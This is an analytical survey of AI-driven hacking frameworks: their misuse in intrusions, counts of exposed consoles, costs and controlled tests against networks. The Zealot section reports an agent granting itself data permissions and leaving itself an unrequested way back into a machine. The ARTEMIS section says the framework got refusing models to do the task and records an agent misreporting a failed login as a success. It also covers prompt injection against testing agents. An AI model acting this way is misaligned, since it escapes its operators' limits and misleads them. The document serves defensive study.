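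Cairn probably accounts for a larger share of published cases than of actual attacks. NorForge and Amazon found its operators because the operators had left a web console open, and a tool that runs through Telegram has no such console to find.

A case from November 30 also depended on an attacker's mistake. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes an exposed server from which agents running on Cairn and Strix, another agent tool, had breached three payment processors. The attacker had taken 737,793 payment cards and more than four million records. *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that some of the card data included the security codes that online shops ask for. Gambit had documented the theft of at least 600,000 card records from 25 companies in September. Gambit also found Cairn and Strix on its attacker's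 server, so the thefts may overlap, and adding the two totals could count some cards twice.

### Success rates

SOCRadar's three processors and Gambit's 25 companies are counts of successes. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether those successes came from a very effective tool or a poor one run thousands of times.

The number of attempts is known for an earlier Unit 42 case, in which an attacker used DeepSeek through an agent called Hermes. Unit 42 could watch because the agent accidentally exposed its own files by starting a file server. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets through a mix of autonomous and manual work, and Unit 42 confirmed success against three, according to IT Brew. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* quotes Unit 42 as confirming data theft from three targets and command execution on 11 others. It reports that the agent's own attempts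 failed and that the same attacker was using older methods elsewhere. The successes may therefore be due more to the human than to the agent.

The table compares that case with the two large Cairn campaigns and with Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX.

| Campaign | Tried | Succeeded | Rate | What counted as success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Espionage with Cairn (Unit 42) | At least 19 organizations | 10 | At most 53% | Unauthorized access or data taken |
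| Shops and payment systems with Cairn (NorForge) | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 | About 8–10% | Project reached its goal |
| Vapor Panda with ARTEX (CrowdStrike) | Over 200 organizations | 9 | About 4% | Confirmed activity inside the network |
| DeepSeek and manual work (Unit 42) | Over 460 targets | 3 or 14 | Under 1% or about 3% | Confirmed data theft, or that plus running commands |

The fivefold difference in success rate between the spies in the first row and the hacker in the second doesn't measure their relative skill, and the hacker's "over 100" victims don't show a more effective attack than the spies' 10. The spies chose a small number of organizations, gathered passwords for at least one of them in advance, and went back to some with a stronger model, so their rate per organization includes repeat attempts. Their rate per operation would be 40% (10 of 25), assuming one successful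 operation at each victim. The other hacker targeted shops by the hundred and could fail at nine out of ten and still have over 100 victims.

The units also differ, because Unit 42 counted organizations and the NorForge figure is for websites. A large organization may have dozens of websites, so an attacker who tries them all may compromise the organization despite a low success rate per site.

Success also meant something different in each campaign. Unit 42 counted any unauthorized access or data, which could include the 500 records from an open registration page. In the NorForge projects, the operators set the goals, and Radar Digital notes that different groups used different criteria for a finished operation. An agent that reached a site's customer list but failed to install a web shell might count as a success in Unit 42's study and a failure in a NorForge project.

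CrowdStrike counted only intrusions that it could confirm from outside. Counting every success the agents reported might have produced a much higher rate from the same number of break-ins.

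## How widely the tools are deployed

NorForge and Amazon uncovered several Cairn intrusions by finding consoles that operators had left open to the internet. Researchers also look for exposed consoles to estimate how many copies of a framework are running. In the week ending November 24, 2026, the last in their data, they found about 4,200 ARTEX consoles online, but they can't tell how many belonged to intruders.

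### Finding a console from outside

ARTEX and PentAGI both have web consoles that operators open in a browser. If an operator hasn't restricted who can connect, anyone can load the console's page, and researchers call the installation an exposed instance. The page may be only a login form, so an exposed instance isn't necessarily one that anyone can use.

Companies such as Censys regularly contact addresses across the public internet and store what each server sends back. Researchers can then look for the console without logging in to anything, by searching the stored responses for a feature such as its page title or browser tab icon.

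The number of consoles a search finds depends on which feature it looks for. Titles are easy to change, and YAC News reports that some ARTEX forks use innocuous ones. The icon has been more reliable so far. According to The Hacker News, every ARTEX build has the same icon, including an English translation and renamed forks. About three-quarters of the exposed consoles also used the framework's default port, the numbered channel on which a server accepts connections, so a search limited to that port would have missed the rest.

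### The counts

Censys published its count of ARTEX on November 5. Poireault (2026), in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, reports that Censys researcher Silas Cutler found 1,465 internet-connected machines (hosts) with an exposed ARTEX console. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving roughly 815 that look distinct. One customer may have set up a whole block, or a hosting company may offer ARTEX preinstalled, so there could be far fewer operators than hosts.

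Check Point published its own count on the same day. It identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, of which 1,608 were still live and publicly accessible.

The FBI then wrote on November 13 that researchers had identified more than 1,600 exposed consoles as of early November. The difference between 1,465 and 1,600 may not reflect growth, because Censys and Check Point both published on November 5, and a gap of about 10% could easily come from differences in method or scan date. Greig credits the higher figure to Censys, but Censys's own page, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), still gives 1,465 after an update on November 9, so the FBI more likely took its number from Check Point.

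Cisco Talos reported more than 700 reachable PentAGI instances on November 13, after searching Censys's records for page titles containing the tool's name. That is about half of Censys's total for ARTEX, but close to the 815 ARTEX installations that appeared to be distinct. Cisco Talos does not mention removing duplicates, so it is hard to say how much more widely ARTEX was deployed at that point.

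The longest record comes from the security company Intezer, whose results The Hacker News described on December 4. Intezer searched for the ARTEX icon in data that another company, Validin, collected between June 1 and November 24. It found 8,427 consoles, 7,596 of which first appeared after the author withdrew the code on October 8.

| Published | Researchers | Tool | What they counted | Result |
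|---|---|---|---|---:|
| November 5 | Censys | ARTEX | Hosts with an exposed console | 1,465 |
| November 5 | Check Point | ARTEX | Live, publicly accessible systems | 1,608 |
| November 5 | Check Point | ARTEX | All systems that had hosted it | 2,557 |
| November 13 | Cisco Talos | PentAGI | Reachable pages with the tool's name in the title | Over 700 |
| December 4 | Intezer | ARTEX | Consoles with the icon, final week of data | About 4,200 |
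| December 4 | Intezer | ARTEX | Consoles with the icon, June 1 to November 24 | 8,427 |

Intezer's total of 8,427 includes every console it found since June, while the 4,200 is closer to the number online now. Intezer also counted by internet address, so a console that an operator moved to a new server appears twice. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. That figure probably understates how long they last, because about half were still online in the final week and their full lifetimes were unknown. At least 1,458 stayed up for 30 days or more.

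#### Growth since October

Intezer's weekly series is the best evidence of growth because it uses one method throughout. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. The increase in live consoles from Check Point's 1,608 to Intezer's 4,200 in under three weeks may come partly from the change of method. Intezer counted every console that was online at any time during a week, which gives a higher figure than a check at a single moment.

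The Hacker News presents the growth as the opposite of what the takedown was meant to achieve. The withdrawal didn't stop people from installing ARTEX, but it may not have caused the rise either. CrowdStrike had published its report on the South Korean attacks the day before, so many people first heard of the tool that week. The English translation also appeared on the day the original disappeared, which let people who don't read Chinese use the program.

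Among consoles with a readable title, 80% had a Chinese interface, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. The language of the installed version may not match the operator's. For example, an English speaker who installed ARTEX in September would probably have had to use the Chinese version.

Switzerland's cyber agency also said the number of internet-accessible AI agents has almost doubled since October. This is consistent with the ARTEX counts, but "AI agents" is a much broader category that could include customer service assistants and coding agents unrelated to hacking.

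### Who is running them

Security researchers install ARTEX too. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes lab tests in which two companies, NebuSec in San Francisco and Baldur Security in Denmark, ran the framework against systems they had prepared themselves. A scan could not distinguish an intruder's exposed console from one in such a lab, or from one run by a student trying out the program at home or by the manufacturer's own security team testing its supplier portal.

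TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* goes too far in describing "around 1,500 malicious instances", because the same article reports Censys's warning that not all of them are malicious.

The other software on a host can give some idea of its operator's purpose. Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 hosts, or 10.6%, also ran other software that it classes as a threat. Some of this was C2 software that intruders often use, such as Vshell and Cobalt Strike. But the category also includes ScopeSentry, an inventory program by ARTEX's author, and other frameworks such as CyberStrikeAI, which was on 70 of the hosts. An authorized tester might reasonably have any of these except a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike. The 155 is therefore a poor count of intruders, because it may include authorized testers and miss intruders who keep their C2 software on a separate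 server.

Open file directories are more revealing. According to Poireault, 32 ARTEX hosts had publicly accessible directories containing tools for different stages of an attack, including programs to leave on a victim's machine. TechRadar reports that one exposed the operator's entire home directory, including a history of typed commands. But a security tester's directory could contain similar tools, so investigators would need something like a list of victims or stolen data to be confident that a host was used in an attack.

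Such files can also go unnoticed for a long time. Censys later found that the attacker's directories in the South Korean bank case had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike described them. The evidence was available while the campaign was still developing.

#### What scans miss

An outside scan will not find an ARTEX console if its operator puts it behind a firewall or allows connections only through a VPN. Censys thinks overall deployment is "likely higher" than its count, and the FBI writes that it is likely "significantly higher". Neither gives an estimate, and making one seems difficult when consoles can be hidden.

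Scans probably miss careful intruders, the operators who matter most, more often than they miss students or hobbyists. A careful intruder has good reason to hide the console, while a student or hobbyist may accept the default settings. Scans also miss tools that need no web console, such as Hephaestus.

Even an exact count of installations would only roughly indicate how much harm the tools do. Vapor Panda used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, whereas 30 students who each ran a console for a class would add 30 installations to the count without attacking anyone.

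The largest uncertainty is the share of consoles run by intruders. Censys found 815 installations that appear distinct. If intruders ran a tenth of them, that would be about 80, and if they ran half, about 400. No published scan narrows that range much, and it is far wider than the disagreement between Censys and Check Point.

### Forks, stars and downloads

Interest on GitHub grew even faster than the number of consoles. The English translation had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks after less than seven weeks, according to The Hacker News. The original had at most about 2,000 stars after ten weeks. On November 20, the translation gained a new fork about every two minutes, or roughly 720 a day.

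Starring or forking a project takes one click. Intezer was finding around 1,000 new consoles of all versions in a week, so most people who copied the translation probably never ran it on a publicly reachable server. Some will have run it privately, and others may have wanted to read the code or save a copy in case it disappeared.

ReversingLabs grouped its 184 builds into 11 fork families, each a line of versions that somebody has changed and developed separately. These families are different from the thousands of forks on GitHub, many of which may be identical copies. YAC News reports that all the families share the same core, though some have new names such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver.

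Because the 11 families share a core, defenders may be able to detect all of them by how ARTEX behaves. Detection based on a name or page title may work on only one family. There may well be more than 11, since ReversingLabs could classify only the samples it had. The FBI also mentions a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO, without naming the seller.

#### The backdoored package

Docker Hub is a public registry of prebuilt software packages, which many people prefer because installing a framework from source code takes some effort. A November 6 research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warned that an ARTEX package there contained a hidden backdoor. According to YAC News, the backdoor gave outsiders control of the computer that ran the package. Users had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and 62 exposed instances were running it between November 2 and 4.

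The two numbers differ so much partly because one person may download a package several times, and automated systems may download it again whenever they rebuild a server. Other copies were probably on private networks or no longer running by November. The 62 instances would be about 4% of the exposed consoles that Censys counted that week, so most operators with a public console had installed ARTEX some other way or had a clean package.

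The backdoor endangered the operators' targets as well as the operators. An ARTEX installation can hold the keys to the operator's model accounts, lists of targets, and the weaknesses the agents have found in them. If an authorized tester ran the package, an unknown third party could have learned of the client's unrepaired flaws, and if an intruder ran it, passwords stolen from a victim could have reached a second criminal. The Cloud Security Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. Its note relies on a disclosure by one independent researcher.

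### Which models attackers use

A scan can find a console but normally can't identify the model behind it, because the framework contacts the model separately. The best evidence on models comes from the ten ARTEX databases that Check Point found open. Models from the DeepSeek Flash family appeared most often, according to *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of Check Point's study. TechRadar reports that the attacker's main model in the South Korean case was also a Flash model.

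The FBI writes that Flash models dominate on attacker-controlled instances because of their capabilities, their fairly low cost and the lack of guardrails.

One campaign in Antipov's account shows how much the cost of running a model matters. Over two weeks in October, agents attacked ten services that sell certificates for signing iPhone apps. They processed 36 billion tokens at an estimated cost of $700 to $1,500, or about two to four cents per million tokens. They stole more than 300 certificates, but only three were usable, so each usable one cost about $230 to $500. With a model ten times as expensive, the same three certificates would have cost $7,000 to $15,000.

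In the second campaign, agents attacked 13 sites that traded in stolen game accounts and found more than 190,000 sets of login details for the game *Honor of Kings*. Researchers tested a sample and about 3.3% still worked, which suggests around 6,000 usable accounts. The five-day operation cost $180 to $360, or three to six cents per usable account, so an attacker can afford agents that fail most of the time.

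The ten databases come from about 0.4% of the systems that Check Point identified. The FBI's statement sounds more general but may be based largely on the same databases. The choice of model also varies between frameworks. In Unit 42's study, the spies who used Cairn used Zhipu's GLM slightly more often than DeepSeek.

Attackers could stop preferring cheap models if they no longer pay for them. Censys found 43 ARTEX hosts that also ran gateway or reseller software, which passes requests on to models and can let several users share an account. Greig reports that Amazon found groups linked to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then using the stolen accounts to run the search for more. Price matters little to these groups, so they can use the most capable model they have stolen credentials for, as long as it doesn't refuse the work.

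## The RuntimeWire list of 18 offensive AI packages

ARTEX and PentAGI are two of many such programs that anyone can download. On November 8, 2026, the startup news site RuntimeWire published a list of 18, extending a researcher's post on X. Security teams can search their own systems for the names on the list. RuntimeWire notes that Google's October 30 warning does not name one of the entries, CyberStrike, so being listed does not mean that Google's investigators had caught attackers using the tool. Most of the 18 are legitimate testing tools with no public record of misuse.

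### Types of tool and evidence of misuse

The table sorts the packages by type and by the evidence public in early December 2026. "Documented intrusion" means a break-in that investigators have described and linked to the tool. "Reported abuse" is weaker evidence and includes scanning, attacks with unknown results, and criminals' own claims.

| Type | Documented intrusions | Reported abuse | None found |
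|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent framework | ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, Strix | PentAGI | CyberStrike, RedAmon, Shannon, CAI |
| Research prototype | – | – | PentestGPT, hackingBuddyGPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot, MAPTA, AutoPentester |
| Assistant for a human tester | – | – | Nebula, BugTraceAI |
| Tool server for other agents | – | HexStrike AI | – |

The types overlap. PentestGPT began as university research but was designed to advise a human tester. BugTraceAI started as an aid to manual testing, though newer versions do more by themselves.

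Several of the frameworks are mainly for people who test their own software. Strix's developers offer it to engineers and security teams who want to find and fix flaws in their apps. Its agents run the program, look for weaknesses and try to confirm each one with a working demonstration. Shannon reads a web application's source code before attacking a running copy, so it is more useful to the owner than to an intruder who has never seen the code. The project page for *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)* describes it as a kit for security professionals to build offensive and defensive automation.

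HexStrike AI is mainly a tool server for other AI programs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it connects to more than 150 tools and has dozens of specialized agents. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) puts the number of agents at more than 150, probably by counting the tools as agents.

#### The borderline cases

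Strix is in the first column because of SOCRadar's case of the three payment processors. PentAGI and HexStrike AI are harder to place. According to TrustedSec, Google's October paper documents the two tools in intrusion investigations, which would move them one column to the left. But the two examples TrustedSec repeats from the paper are about ARTEX. One describes rapid probing of permissions in Amazon's cloud, and the other describes hundreds of logged events during an attempt to run commands on a web server. The most specific public case for PentAGI is still someone's use of an adapted version to scan organizations across Asia.

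The early evidence of HexStrike AI's misuse came from crime forums, where users claimed in September 2025 to have exploited three newly disclosed Citrix flaws with it. Some offered lists of apparently vulnerable machines for sale. Check Point Research noticed this "dark web chatter" within hours of the tool's release. The posts are good evidence that criminals were interested in the tool, but they don't reliably show that the attacks worked, because people who sell access to machines have a reason to exaggerate how easily they can break in. Google's May 2026 report of an attack on a Japanese technology firm is better evidence, but it is not clear how far that attacker got.

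#### The twelve with no known misuse

Security companies expected misuse of some of these tools before anyone had reported a case. In July 2026, Resecurity analyzed seven offensive tools, including CyberStrike, PentestGPT and Nebula, and expected criminals and foreign adversaries to use AI to scale up their attacks. *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents* (Paganini, 2026) covered the analysis, but its title presents the expected use as already happening.

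The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because a program that runs in a terminal (a text window on the operator's own computer) has no web console for researchers to find. An attacker could have used one of these tools for months without anyone linking it to the break-ins.

### CyberStrike and CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrike and CyberStrikeAI are different products, and the public evidence of misuse concerns CyberStrikeAI.

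According to its documentation, CyberStrike runs from a terminal. The tester connects it to an existing AI subscription, names a target and describes what to test. More than 13 specialized agents follow published testing standards for websites, phone apps and cloud systems. The program can run offline with a local model, for instance in a classified laboratory. The documentation limits use to authorized testing.

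CyberStrikeAI has a web console and covers more of an attack, including C2. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in late September 2026 and discontinued the open-source version two months later. The tool already had a poor reputation before the sale. Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* links it to the attacker who breached hundreds of Fortinet FortiGate firewalls. The article also reports research by the security company Team Cymru suggesting that the tool's original developer had "some ties" to the Chinese government. Such ties would not show that the government directed any attack, since anyone could download the tool.

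#### Two recent cases

The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an attacker's exposed server that the security company TrendAI analyzed in October. The attacker had divided the work among 44 agents, which could also generate fake login pages in Japanese. The agents had checked whether suspected weaknesses were real ("validation activity") at at least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The platform had generated a report on each organization in the same format, with an index of evidence. The number of organizations breached may be much lower than the number tested.

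Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that went further. The intruder was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command that Microsoft's investigators recovered, and had web shells on three more servers after 13 minutes. When direct connections out of the network failed, the intruder set up one of those servers as a relay. The timings leave out any earlier preparation, and a person may have been guiding the work, but the individual steps were about as fast as those in the fastest ARTEX cases.

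Microsoft's account of this intrusion, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), adds to the confusion over names. Its topic label is "CyberStrike", and its web address ends in the same word. Decipher identifies the tool as CyberStrikeAI, and the web console it describes fits that product. A reader who relied on the label would attribute the intrusion to CyberStrike instead of CyberStrikeAI. A security team that made this mistake could block a program its testers use legitimately, or assume that ThreatBook had withdrawn CyberStrike.

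A search for the shorter name may return both products, depending on how it works, so a defender has to check the software's maker and source before drawing any conclusion.

### What the research prototypes were built to test

A third of the list comes from academic papers. The models tested in them are now far out of date, so the papers are best read as a history of how researchers gradually handed parts of a penetration test over to language models.

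*PentestGPT* (Deng et al., 2023) describes a program that suggests one step at a time to a human tester, who carries it out and pastes the result back. Deng and colleagues found that models lost track of long tests, so one part of the program maintains a tree of tasks. A second part turns a chosen task into commands, and a third condenses the output. ARTEX's shared graph addresses the same memory problem, but ARTEX doesn't need a person to paste in results.

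*Getting pwn'd by AI* (Happe and Cito, 2023) automated one narrow part of the work. It connected a model to a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine and let the model run commands, read the output and try again to gain higher privileges. hackingBuddyGPT grew out of this research and is a useful small example of the agent loop because it has little code around the model.

Later papers divided the work among several agents. *PentestAgent* (Shen et al., 2024) used separate agents for reconnaissance, planning and exploitation, and let them look up technical knowledge that the model lacked. *VulnBot* (Kong et al., 2025) organized the tasks in a graph showing which ones depended on others. *AutoPentester* (Ginige et al., 2025) was designed to reduce the human effort that PentestGPT still required.

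David and Gervais (2025) described MAPTA in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*. MAPTA solved 80 of 104 practice challenges for about $21 in total, or roughly 27 cents per solved challenge. It solved every challenge involving certain configuration mistakes but none involving blind SQL injection, in which the tester has to infer a database's contents from indirect signs.

These scores are a poor guide to what the same programs could do with a current model, if the old code still works with one. But ARTEX does not look like a sudden invention, because researchers had published the main parts of its design in these papers, including separate agents and a structured record of tasks, well before July 2026.

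### Why the list is not a ranking of danger

Since the model and the access matter as well as the framework, an obscure research prototype with a strong model and a stolen administrator password could do more damage than ARTEX with neither. The list also leaves out Hephaestus and two of the seven tools in Resecurity's analysis, T3MP3ST and XBOW. The Hacker News reports that Italian and Swiss agencies have since warned about attacks using DeepSeek Harness, which is also missing from the list. No list of packages would have covered the improvised setup used in the six-hour credential theft.

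Searching a company's network for the 18 names will mostly find software that its own staff installed. Finding no matches doesn't rule out an intrusion, because the main frameworks run on the operator's own server. A match is still worth following up, because someone may be running an automated attack tool inside the network without permission, or an intruder may have installed one on a compromised machine.

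If the manufacturer finds Strix on one of its software team's computers, it should ask who installed the tool, what the tool is allowed to test and which passwords it holds. Finding Strix on the payroll server would be much more alarming. Names can also mislead, since at least two separate projects are called PentestAgent.

Treating every match as hostile would penalize people trying to find flaws before attackers do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that safeguards built into a model fail when attackers can download the model and run it themselves, so defenders need offensive agents to learn how attacks will unfold. The paper proposes confining those agents to audited cyber ranges (closed practice networks) and using the findings to build agents that can only defend.

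That restriction would rule out how most of the 18 projects operate, since their users can aim them at any network. It would leave intruders with fewer ready-made tools, but a small company that can't afford regular penetration tests would lose a cheap way to test its own website. The argument for publishing is strongest for tools that need the owner's source code, and weaker for those that include C2 and can keep control of a machine after the break-in.

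### Abandoned projects inside company software

The list can also help a company find one of these tools that it built into its own software years earlier and forgot about. Such a tool is a risk even if nobody misuses it.

A developer might add a testing tool to the build system, the programs that check and package the company's code. The build system can easily keep running the tool every night after the developer changes jobs and the project's maintainers stop work. Any flaws that researchers later find in the tool or the software it relies on remain unfixed. The tool may also still have a key to the source code, a paid model account and passwords for test systems.

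This could arise even with a project that is still maintained, such as Strix. Strix can check each proposed code change automatically, which makes it a natural addition to a build system. One copy on GitHub has been read-only since its owner archived it on December 11, 2025, but its page still advertises the automatic checks as new. A company that installed the archived copy would have to switch to a maintained one to get fixes.

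Someone can also take over the account of an abandoned project's former maintainer, or register a package name that has become free, and publish a harmful update that build systems install automatically. People do plant malicious code in this kind of software, as with the backdoored ARTEX package on Docker Hub. ThreatBook has warned users to question the safety of CyberStrikeAI forks, which numbered more than 1,300 before the withdrawal. The warning is reasonable, though ThreatBook benefits if users distrust the free copies, because it now sells a closed edition to verified enterprises.

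Old agents, unlike ordinary abandoned libraries, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text they read from the systems they test contains hidden instructions. An agent that follows those instructions may attack its own user. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics and Per Mannermaa Rynning of Oracle warned in 2025 that such a test could end with the attacker controlling the tester's computers, The Hacker News reported. Alias Robotics itself makes one of these agents, CAI. Maintainers can add defenses as researchers discover new attacks, but a copy that nobody updates will remain vulnerable.

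## Controlled tests of AI agents against networks

In a controlled test, researchers can compare people with AI agents by giving both the same network, instructions and amount of time, which incident investigators can't do. Few tests have included people, though. In most, researchers compare AI models with one another or check whether an agent can complete an attack at all.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

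The best comparison with humans is still the ARTEMIS study, first released in December 2025. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested ten security professionals and several agents on a university's computer science networks. The networks were in use at the time and had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (separately addressed parts of a network).

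Each professional received $2,000, an account with student permissions and a ready-made virtual machine, and agreed to work for at least 10 hours. The agents used the same virtual machine. ARTEMIS has a supervisor that assigns tasks to sub-agents, much like ARTEX's planner, and a separate module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

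Each finding's score combined ratings for detection difficulty, exploitation difficulty and severity, with severity ranging from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got no points for exploitation difficulty and lost points equal to a fifth of that rating. For example, a participant who found a critical flaw rated 5 for detection and 5 for exploitation would earn 18 points with a working exploit and 12 without. This scoring favors intricate attacks, whereas commercial testers and intruders usually look for easy flaws first.

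| Rank | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Professional 8 | 4 | 100% | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
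| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The multi-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring method, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The GPT-5 version beat the next human by 0.2 points, a negligible difference. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for proper statistical tests, and the winning professional had done a lot of reconnaissance before the timed period began.

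The second place and the cost of $18 an hour given in the abstract belong to different versions. The multi-model version came second and cost $59 an hour in model fees, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh. Over the ten scored hours, each valid finding cost about $30 for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the multi-model version and $87 for an average professional at $60 an hour. The agents' figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched them throughout and of anyone needed to weed out false findings.

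Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 submissions were wrong, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, an agent reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server had replied successfully, but the server had sent it back to the login page. The agents in Check Point's cryptocurrency case made much the same mistake in 2026.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a web page for controlling Windows machines remotely. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, reported only minor misconfigurations on the same page and moved on. But working in text helped both versions of ARTEMIS get into an old server that none of the professionals got into, because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page.

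When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed but humans had found, it found each at least once. So its main weakness was noticing flaws, and it had less trouble exploiting them.

Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and found nothing, but ARTEMIS got the same models to do it. Whether a model refuses therefore depends partly on the framework around it.

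Newer models have since overtaken every model in the study, so its ranking is an early result that probably understates what agents can do now. A more lasting limitation is that the agents faced no real opposition, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through flagged actions they would normally have stopped.

### Zealot and the cloud

Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks built a system called Zealot to test whether AI agents could attack a cloud environment from start to finish without a person guiding each decision. The work followed Anthropic's report in November 2025 that AI had carried out 80–90% of a state-sponsored espionage campaign.

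Zealot has a supervisor and three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud accounts. Unlike ARTEX's workers, which share a graph, Zealot's specialists see only the instruction the supervisor writes for them. They report their discoveries to the supervisor, and only the supervisor reads the full record. Unit 42 chose this design because agents without central control repeated each other's work or interfered with each other. The specialists take turns, so the test provides little evidence about the benefits of parallel work.

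The researchers planted flaws in an isolated Google Cloud environment and gave Zealot a single instruction, to steal sensitive data from a Google database service. Zealot's agents found a connected network and a vulnerable web application in it, which gave them a cloud credential. They then picked out a dataset labeled "production", but the credential didn't let them read it. One agent exported the data to storage it had created and gave itself permission to read it there. Nobody had told the agents how to do any of this. In at least one case, an agent also left itself a way back into a machine without being asked.

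People still had to step in when the agents got stuck. The network agent often surveyed one interesting-looking address exhaustively, even though a human observer could see at once that it was irrelevant. Unit 42 had aimed for a purely autonomous system but concluded that some human attention was important to avoid wasting resources. An intruder may care less about such waste, as the long dead end in the medical imaging case suggests.

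Zealot shows that agents can complete this kind of attack when a path exists, but not how often they would succeed. Unit 42 doesn't name the models or report the number of runs. It warns that agents can find and combine flaws "in seconds" but gives no timings for its own test.

A July 2026 exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers part of this gap. AISI engineers had several models look for weaknesses in the institute's own cloud research platform, where nobody had planted any. Using less than £150 worth of tokens, one model found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The engineers could follow the chain once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

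### AISI's simulated networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. The best known is The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack as 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Because the 20 hours is an estimate, the range doesn't allow a comparison with people like the one in the ARTEMIS study.

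In March 2026, AISI published results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power used during the test produced about the same gain in performance, with no sign of a plateau. A test with a tight computing budget can therefore make a model look weaker than it would be for an intruder who runs it on a stolen account and doesn't pay for the computing.

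None of the seven models finished the range, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in April. A later version, which AISI had tested by May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

#### Zero Energy

On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route that its designers left open on purpose, so the models had to find flaws that AISI didn't know about.

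Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three Windows domains, for corporate, management and research use. It also has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started on a machine with network access but had no login details. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research domain, and they had no instructions on how to do it.

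GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines mostly used GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

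Twelve successes in a row is impressive, but a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak. The methods behind the successes may matter more than their number. AISI says the two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments they designed, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

AISI also lists many limits. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't describe what the public could do with the model. An important Windows password protection was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which Zorz notes is unusual for a company today.

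The most important problem was that the range's router was misconfigured. It let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards this as "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence about privilege escalation and lateral movement but poor evidence about initial access, which AISI plans to test separately in the next version.

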